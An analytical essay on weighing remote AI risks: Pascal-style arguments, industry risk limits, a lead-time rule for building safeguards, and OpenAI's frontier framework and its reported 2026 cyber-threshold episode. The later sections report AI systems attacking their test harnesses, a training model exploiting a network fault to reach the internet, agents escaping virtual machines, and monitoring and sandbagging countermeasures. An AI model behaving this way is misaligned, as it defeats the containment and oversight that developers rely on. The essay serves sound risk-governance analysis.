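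Hansson also asks whether the alternative could just as easily cause the feared effect. The possibility that a new chemical has unknown dangers is a poor reason to prefer another unstudied chemical.

The test works only if the two sides are equally well supported. An AI that helps people design pathogens may cause a pandemic, and an AI that helps design vaccines may stop one, but these effects don't automatically cancel out. Both have known mechanisms, so planners can investigate how much each would change the risk, who would use it and how soon. For example, releasing a pathogen may take a week, while vaccinating a continent may take a year. Hansson also treats some features of a technology as reasons to take even poorly understood dangers more seriously, including real novelty, effects with no natural limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems such as the climate. Advanced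 AI has at least the first of these features and probably the others.

Dangers from *not* building a system deserve the same treatment. The claim that we may fail to stop the next pandemic without advanced AI concerns a known kind of event, so planners can ask how much AI would help and whether narrower tools would be enough. But the claim that we may fall victim to something nobody has thought of without advanced AI is a mere possibility, and it is just as plausible that this may happen with advanced AI.

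### Policies that help across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of AI risk, rather than a single estimate, and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better defences for hospital computers are an obvious candidate, because criminals already attack hospitals.

A commenter on AI as Normal Technology accepted the rule that policies should help even if the risk is low, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. The question is fair, because a policy can do a little good at every level of risk and still be badly inadequate at the highest. If the true chance of catastrophe were 10%, better hospital computers would be welcome but almost irrelevant. Taken strictly, the rule excludes any precaution that, like most insurance, helps only if the danger is real.

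The rule is most useful for choosing what to do first. It can't show that those first steps are enough, and its result depends on who decides which estimates are credible.

### Ranking three dangers

A planner has money for one of three responses. Each costs the same and would completely remove one danger. All the figures are invented.

| Danger | Expected lives lost | Rank by expected value | Rank with a cut-off at 1 in 10,000 | Rank by precaution | Rank by range of estimates |
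|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 10,000 deaths | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One in a billion chance of losing 10^15 future lives | 1,000,000 | 1 | Ignored | Ignored | 3 |

The precautionary ranking requires extra assumptions. Suppose the 10% comes from a good record of similar events, while the other two probabilities are little more than guesses. The loss of 10 million people ranks first because it is catastrophic and has a realistic cause. The planner can handle the 10,000 deaths with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The loss of 10^15 future lives is left out of the ranking because nobody can describe a realistic way for it to happen. If somebody could, it would rank first as the worst outcome.

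The last column needs a range for each probability and a price for the responses. Suppose the money for one response would save 100 lives if spent on something else. If the 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the first response saves between 500 and 2,000 lives and is worth buying throughout the range. If the 0.1% could be as low as one in a million or as high as 1%, the second saves between 10 and 100,000, so it may be a waste. It would be worthwhile across the whole range if it also saved 90 or more lives in other ways, as cleaner air in public buildings would by reducing flu. The credible range for the third danger's probability includes zero.

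The expected-value column depends most on how much the planner values future people. If the planner counts only the eight billion people alive now, the third danger has an expected loss of 8 lives and falls from first place to last. The third danger's probability matters almost as much. With future people counted, it ties with the second danger at one in 100 billion and with the first at one in a trillion. Nobody knows how to tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so a planner who follows expected value here would spend the whole budget based on a guess.

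Moving the cut-off can change the ranking in a similarly drastic way. Condorcet's cut-off of 1 in 144,768 gives the same ranking as Buffon's 1 in 10,000. But the third danger's probability of one in a billion is far above Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion, so there it counts in full and ranks first again.

The assumption that every response works perfectly also favours the third danger. If the response to that danger had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, it would save 1,000 expected lives instead of a million. If the response were as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, it would save none.

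The danger to 10 million people ranks first or second in every column, so a planner who can't decide which rule is correct could reasonably choose it. With different numbers, there might be no such compromise.

### Is AI catastrophe a Pascal case?

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging. Narayanan and Kapoor bring up the closely related Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because even a minute chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite cost. They say that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, then preventing it should be everyone's top priority all the time, whatever the evidence. They see the same danger even when future lives are left out, since a 1% chance of losing billions of people would still justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They therefore think it very unwise to base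 such calculations on numbers that no method supports.

The published estimates are far higher than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, are above even Buffon's cut-off. If those estimates are anywhere near right, a planner can take the danger seriously for the same reasons people prepare for fires and floods. But the estimates may not be reliable. Members of the public who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 30 million.

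A planner can usually change only a small part of the total risk. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such dangers to voting, where one person's chance of deciding the result is tiny but few people call it fanatical to vote. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a working paper summarised in a forum post, argues that extinction risk still matters to people who discount tiny probabilities. It estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is below Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability but above Condorcet's.

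One way to test whether an argument is Pascalian is to see whether it still holds without counting future lives. Spending $1 billion to reduce the chance of losing eight billion people by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. That is more than the cost of the bednets in Wilkinson's example, for which he cites a 2019 estimate of $3,710 per child saved. But American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Even if the reduction were a thousand times smaller, each life would cost $12.5 million, roughly what those regulators already consider reasonable.

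So one can argue for spending a few billion dollars without assuming 10^15 future people or betting on one-in-a-quadrillion odds, but the argument still needs some evidence that the spending would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know where the 1 in 100,000 comes from. The spending could also increase the risk, for instance if safety research made AI more useful and sped up a race between companies.

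The case for halting AI development is more vulnerable to their objection, because a halt would impose much larger burdens on people who may reject the estimate. The case holds if the chance of catastrophe is several per cent. But someone who thinks the chance is one in 30 million, and supports a permanent halt only because a catastrophe could prevent trillions of people from ever living, is reasoning much as Pascal did when he gave the mugger his wallet.

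### What other industries tolerate

Industries with long experience of rare disasters have set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any system failure that would destroy an airliner have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. They derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from system failures, or about one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the one in 10 million equally among them.

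The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year, and its benchmark for a large early release of radiation is one in 100,000. Meltdowns worldwide have been more frequent than the first benchmark, at about one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. Reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five large ones have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima).

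Britain's Health and Safety Executive set limits on individual risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An industry shouldn't expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a chance below about 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The risks forecast in the tournament look high by this standard. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives each person about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of dying from AI-caused extinction. That is half the British limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. The experts' 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

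These limits were also meant for accidents that kill some people, not everyone. Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and the British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion per year. This is a huge extrapolation, and no test could show that an AI system met such a limit.

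Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss how AI developers could use limits of this kind in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a risk threshold might require that a model increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI follows a similar approach. Developers who sign it have to define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, but the code doesn't set a maximum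 probability of catastrophe.

A hypothetical example shows how a risk threshold could lead to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use a model to kill 1,000 people. Suppose also that ten groups a year would try, and that without safeguards the model would give each a 1% chance of success, or about 10% in total. Safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to run about 3,000 independent, realistic test attempts without a safeguard failure to be 95% confident that the safeguards are this reliable. If it can't run that many tests, or doubts that its testers resemble real criminals, it should set the capability threshold lower, at a level where the model would help those groups much less.

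## Choosing whether to watch, research, prepare or stop

A capability threshold is the point at which a safeguard has to be in place, so a developer has to start building the safeguard before any of its models reaches the threshold. How much earlier depends on how long the work takes and how much warning the developer can expect. Two equally likely dangers can therefore require different responses. A developer can wait for the first signs of trouble before starting on a safeguard that takes a week to build, but usually has to start sooner on one that takes two years.

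### When to begin

A planner should begin work on a safeguard when the time until the capability may arrive is shorter than the safeguard's lead time plus the delay in noticing the capability:

T < L + D

Here T is the time until the capability may arrive, L is the lead time and D is the delay in noticing. The rule includes D because planners work from old information. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and takes another month to interpret the results. A model may have had an ability for four months before anyone at the company knows, and an ability that looks a year away may be only eight months away.

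Suppose a dangerous ability requires a system to complete tasks ten times longer than today's systems can manage, measured by how long the tasks take people. That is about 3.3 doublings, so the ability arrives in about 13 months if task length doubles every four months, or about 23 months if it doubles every seven. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be ready in time only in the slower case, even if work started now.

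If work starts today and there is no delay in noticing, the safeguard will be five months late at the faster speed and five months early at the slower speed. The slower speed therefore leaves room for a noticing delay of up to five months.

The same rule gives the distance at which work should start. With a noticing delay of three months, the planner needs 21 months in all. At the slower speed that is three doublings, so work should start when the ability requires tasks eight times longer than current systems can manage. At the faster speed it is 5.25 doublings, or tasks about 38 times longer. In this example such an ability is less than two years away, though many people would call it remote.

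A planner could take "may arrive" to mean the most likely date or the earliest plausible one, depending on how cautious they want to be. The earliest date is the sensible choice if the safeguard is cheap and won't become obsolete, because starting five months early loses little. If the safeguard is expensive and suits only one design of AI system, a date closer to the most likely one is easier to defend.

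The rule also assumes that the safeguard is worth building. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it costs $10 million and would halve the damage from a billion-dollar attack. If the chance of the attack is 5%, the safeguard saves $25 million on average, which is more than it costs. At 1%, it saves only $5 million and isn't worth building.

At 1%, the planner could still do the work in stages. Suppose that $1 million of research now would cut the remaining lead time to nine months, and that the planner would spend the other $9 million only if warning signs appeared. If the signs always precede a real attack and also appear by mistake 1% of the time, the average cost is $1 million + 2% × $9 million, or $1.18 million. The average saving is still $5 million. The first stage of a safeguard can therefore be worth funding even when the danger is too improbable to justify the whole safeguard,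 as long as the signs come at least nine months before the attack. If they come later, the research is of very little use.

Stopping development instead lengthens T. In the fast case above, a five-month halt would allow enough time to get the safeguard ready. But a halt delays only the developer's own systems, and it begins only once somebody has noticed the danger.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

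OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets five criteria for the dangers the company would measure and prepare for, and it contains no rule based on lead time.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | People can identify a chain of causes by which the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
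| Severe | At least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the framework's scale |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it |

OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires only an identifiable causal pathway and sets no minimum probability, whereas in ordinary English a plausible event is one that could well happen. A chain of ten steps, each with a one in ten chance, would meet the criterion, although the chance of the whole chain is one in ten billion. OpenAI considers probability later, when it judges how likely severe harm is from a particular model with its safeguards in place.

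It is reasonable to leave probability out at the start because nobody can check the estimates. But the criterion rules out very little, so selection depends mostly on the other four. A danger with a one in ten chance could therefore miss the list while one with a one in ten billion chance gets onto it.

The fifth criterion comes closest to the lead-time rule. If a harm builds slowly and can be repaired, people can respond after it begins, so preparing years ahead helps less. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but some slow harms also take a long time to remedy. A chatbot that shifts political opinion a little every month would give plenty of warning, yet a law against it might take years to pass. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

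Dangers that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories, of which there are three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that greatly increase an existing kind of risk, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that open a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical.

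OpenAI can make a danger a Research Category if it does not meet the criteria for a Tracked Category but could still contribute to severe harm. The Research Categories are sandbagging, acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, publish summaries where it can, and review them periodically. Any of them could later become a Tracked Category.

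### When nobody can measure the danger

Even a terrible danger can fail the second criterion. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category partly because the expertise needed to build them is classified, so the company can't study the subject fully on its own. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting nuclear material. Only the barriers are a reason to think the danger less likely, because secrecy just limits what the company can learn about it.

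If no test exists for a danger, D has no upper limit, because a model could have the ability for years before anyone noticed. Taken literally, the lead-time rule would then require work on every safeguard at once. Nobody has the resources for that, so research is the natural first response, because a working test reduces D to a few months and lets the planner use the rule again.

Developers can act on such a danger in the meantime. For sandbagging, OpenAI suggests testing in a way that overcomes it or else using a "conservative upper bound" on the model's real ability. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill, and researchers can't rule out that it is hiding up to 20 points. The developer would then choose safeguards for a model that scores 60. For long periods of unsupervised action, OpenAI suggests using a threshold set for a danger that it can measure. Once a model reaches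 High in any Tracked Category, the company would have to report on its safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself.

A poor test can also be better than none. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, accepts that the company can't put a model into every situation it might encounter. One of its studies looked at models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

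So the tests put the models in roughly the right order but get their level of capability wrong. The order may be enough for choosing which of two models to release. But a capability threshold depends on the level, so a test with this fault could lead a developer to place a model above the threshold when it is below, or the reverse.

Other developers and regulators have responded differently to poor measurement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so they can't leave it out just because the tests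 are weak.

OpenAI now works under both approaches. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements such as the EU's, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own view of the most serious risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, but the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI's obligation to assess a danger that is hard to measure can therefore depend on which framework applies.

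Anthropic's approach seems the best of these for a danger that is already close, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is best placed to reduce it. It would be a bad rule to apply to every remote possibility, since nobody can rule most of them out. It is also much easier to follow when the protections already exist.

### The Critical threshold for cyberattacks

The April 2025 framework is also an example of a developer defining a danger in advance but leaving the safeguards for later. OpenAI wrote that a model would reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it could either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI listed no safeguards for this threshold, only its instruction to halt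 until it had specified some.

This must have looked like a distant problem. OpenAI wrote at the time that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It also promised to start work on safeguards once a system appeared likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Under that promise, the work starts in response to a particular system, so OpenAI has at most the time between first suspecting what that system can do and needing to use it.

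OpenAI did prepare for the lower threshold. In December 2025, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It had a second reason to slow down, because in July AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

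The two-week pause that OpenAI reported on 18 August covered reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI had also paused many other research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and wrote that meeting the new standards had brought great cost and delays.

Monitoring was one of the new costs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the share varies a lot between jobs. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to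 pause the work.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had solved every problem in a test that involved turning known flaws into working attacks. In assessments led by human experts, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

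The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only barrier and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, such as automatic checks on requests and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

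OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. By the 3/n rule, Astra's result is more reassuring if it comes from a larger number of tests.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also mistakenly block users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

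The research systems still had a faulty setting in the service that looks up internet addresses, and on 20 September a model in training exploited it to get limited access to the internet. Training and testing then stopped for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

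In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Terra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI says that Terra matches Astra on one test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* describes a release to users including all of ChatGPT's paying individual subscribers, with the protections built for Astra. The article still cites the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI had expected to update before any model became Critical.

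The company later put GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, at the same level and limited it to approved customers. In controlled tests, agents using this model alongside other models broke out of isolated virtual computers and ran code on the machines hosting them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI used the findings to repair its own systems.

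By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, but that isolation alone wouldn't be enough. It therefore adds monitoring and has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the barriers to find weaknesses.

It had also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI admits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a new system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, every request to run a model through it fails too.

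### What the delay in preparing cost

The first warning about Astra came almost 16 months after the framework was published, and the decision that the safeguards were good enough came only 25 days later. A safeguard that took 18 months to build would have been late even if OpenAI had started on it the day the framework was published.

Some of the preparation probably couldn't have started that early. Engineers can't train a detector on the internal activity of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a detailed plan from April 2025 might have suited the wrong kind of model. OpenAI also built on several of its safeguards for High models when it prepared Astra, so its work in the meantime was still useful.

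But several of the later measures have little to do with Astra's design. Cutting research computers off from the internet, removing unnecessary access and building a central way to stop any job are ordinary security engineering, and OpenAI could have done much of this in 2025. A planner can therefore postpone the preparations that depend on the future system and start the rest early.

The instruction to halt was a substitute for preparing safeguards in advance. It is attractive because a developer spends nothing on safeguards for a danger that never comes, but if the danger does come, the developer loses time while under pressure from competitors. OpenAI stopped only parts of its development, and announced the formal finding and its approval of the safeguards together. It never had to follow the instruction in full, so the case doesn't show whether a company would stop everything for as long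 as it took to prepare the safeguards.

Competitors make a long halt harder. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. But other companies may also slow down. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, writes that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any security incidents.

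### Why one arrival proves little about the rest

People discuss the cyber threshold because models reached it, and they rarely write about thresholds that no model has come near. The cyber case is therefore not enough reason for developers to prepare early for every remote danger.

Suppose a developer lists twenty remote dangers. Preparing early for each one would cost $50 million, and being unprepared for one that arrives would cost an extra $400 million. If only one arrives, it will look in hindsight as if the developer could have spent $50 million to save $400 million, but nobody knew which one it would be, and preparing for all twenty would have cost $1 billion. At these figures, early preparation saves money only if more than one danger in eight arrives. If preparation cost $5 million per danger, the threshold would be one in eighty.

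To apply this, a planner needs to know how many of the dangers on the original list have appeared, which a single success story can't show. An earlier list included an irresistibly persuasive AI, which OpenAI once watched for and which hasn't appeared.

The cyber threshold was also an unusually good candidate for early work. Criminals were already breaking into computers, researchers had tests that showed how quickly models were improving, and OpenAI had treated its models as High for six months before the warning about Astra. None of this is true of self-copying molecular machines. The case shows that the ability arrived before OpenAI was ready for it, but a model reaching the threshold is poor evidence of how often criminals using it would succeed in causing harm.

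### Matching the measure to the capability expected

Mowshowitz offers a way to decide which measures depend on believing in more remote capabilities. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), he argued that sincere disagreements about AI usually come down to what people expect it will be able to do. He distinguishes people who accept only what AI can do now, people who expect it to do a great deal more, and people who expect that, within their natural lifetimes, it will do almost everything better than humans.

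He believes the third claim, but thinks the second is enough to justify nearly every measure that governments were seriously considering at the time. His examples include safety tests of models used only inside companies, independent audits, more alignment research, rules about disclosure and liability, and officials who understand the technology. He thinks these measures have small downsides for what they achieve. People who also expect superintelligence soon will want measures with larger downsides, and some of them want an international pause in developing the most advanced AI.

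So people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on a lot of policy. A planner can defend an audit by pointing to a model that already finds previously unknown flaws in browsers, without mentioning molecular machines. Mowshowitz thinks such machines are rather likely, but he has mostly stopped discussing them, because critics use them to dismiss the rest of his argument and because he expects sufficiently advanced AI to be just as dangerous using only abilities humans already have.

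Whether a measure is cheap needs checking case by case, though. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the system it monitors is a large expense, and a small company may find an audit harder to afford than OpenAI would. What OpenAI's models can already do is a stronger reason for its monitoring than low cost is.

| Measure | What the planner has to expect | Main loss if the expectation is wrong |
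|---|---|---|
| Isolating research systems and building a way to stop them | Systems like today's | Engineering time and slower research |
| Monitoring models that can attack well-protected targets | Systems like today's | About 20% of the computing power monitored |
| Requiring safety cases before training continues | Somewhat more capable systems | Slower releases |
| Working out how countries could verify a pause | A fair chance of much more capable systems | Diplomats' and researchers' time |
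| An international pause | Superintelligence soon, with alignment unsolved | Delay to all the benefits of more advanced AI |

The first three rows have much in common with policies that help across a range of estimates. The fourth is included because of its lead time. Mowshowitz counts the groundwork for slowing development among the cheap measures, and the rule at the start of this section supports doing so. If countries need three years to agree on how to check each other's computing centres, they have to start at least three years before they might want to pause development. They can start while most of them still doubt a pause will ever be necessary.

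The case for the pause depends much more on how capable AI will become. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay compared intelligence to roundness. A ball can always be made rounder, but past a certain point nobody notices the difference. Another expected AI to become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and programming, where computers can generate unlimited practice material, and to improve slowly in most others. If either is right, a pause would delay the benefits of AI to prevent a system that would never have been built. Cyberattacks are partly a matter of programming, so the second commenter's view is no argument against the first two rows of the table.

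Mowshowitz asks people who doubt that superintelligence is coming to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do. Planners can also use such a prediction as a sign to watch for before they support a more burdensome measure. But if a pause would take three years to negotiate, the sign will help only if it appears at least three years before the danger.
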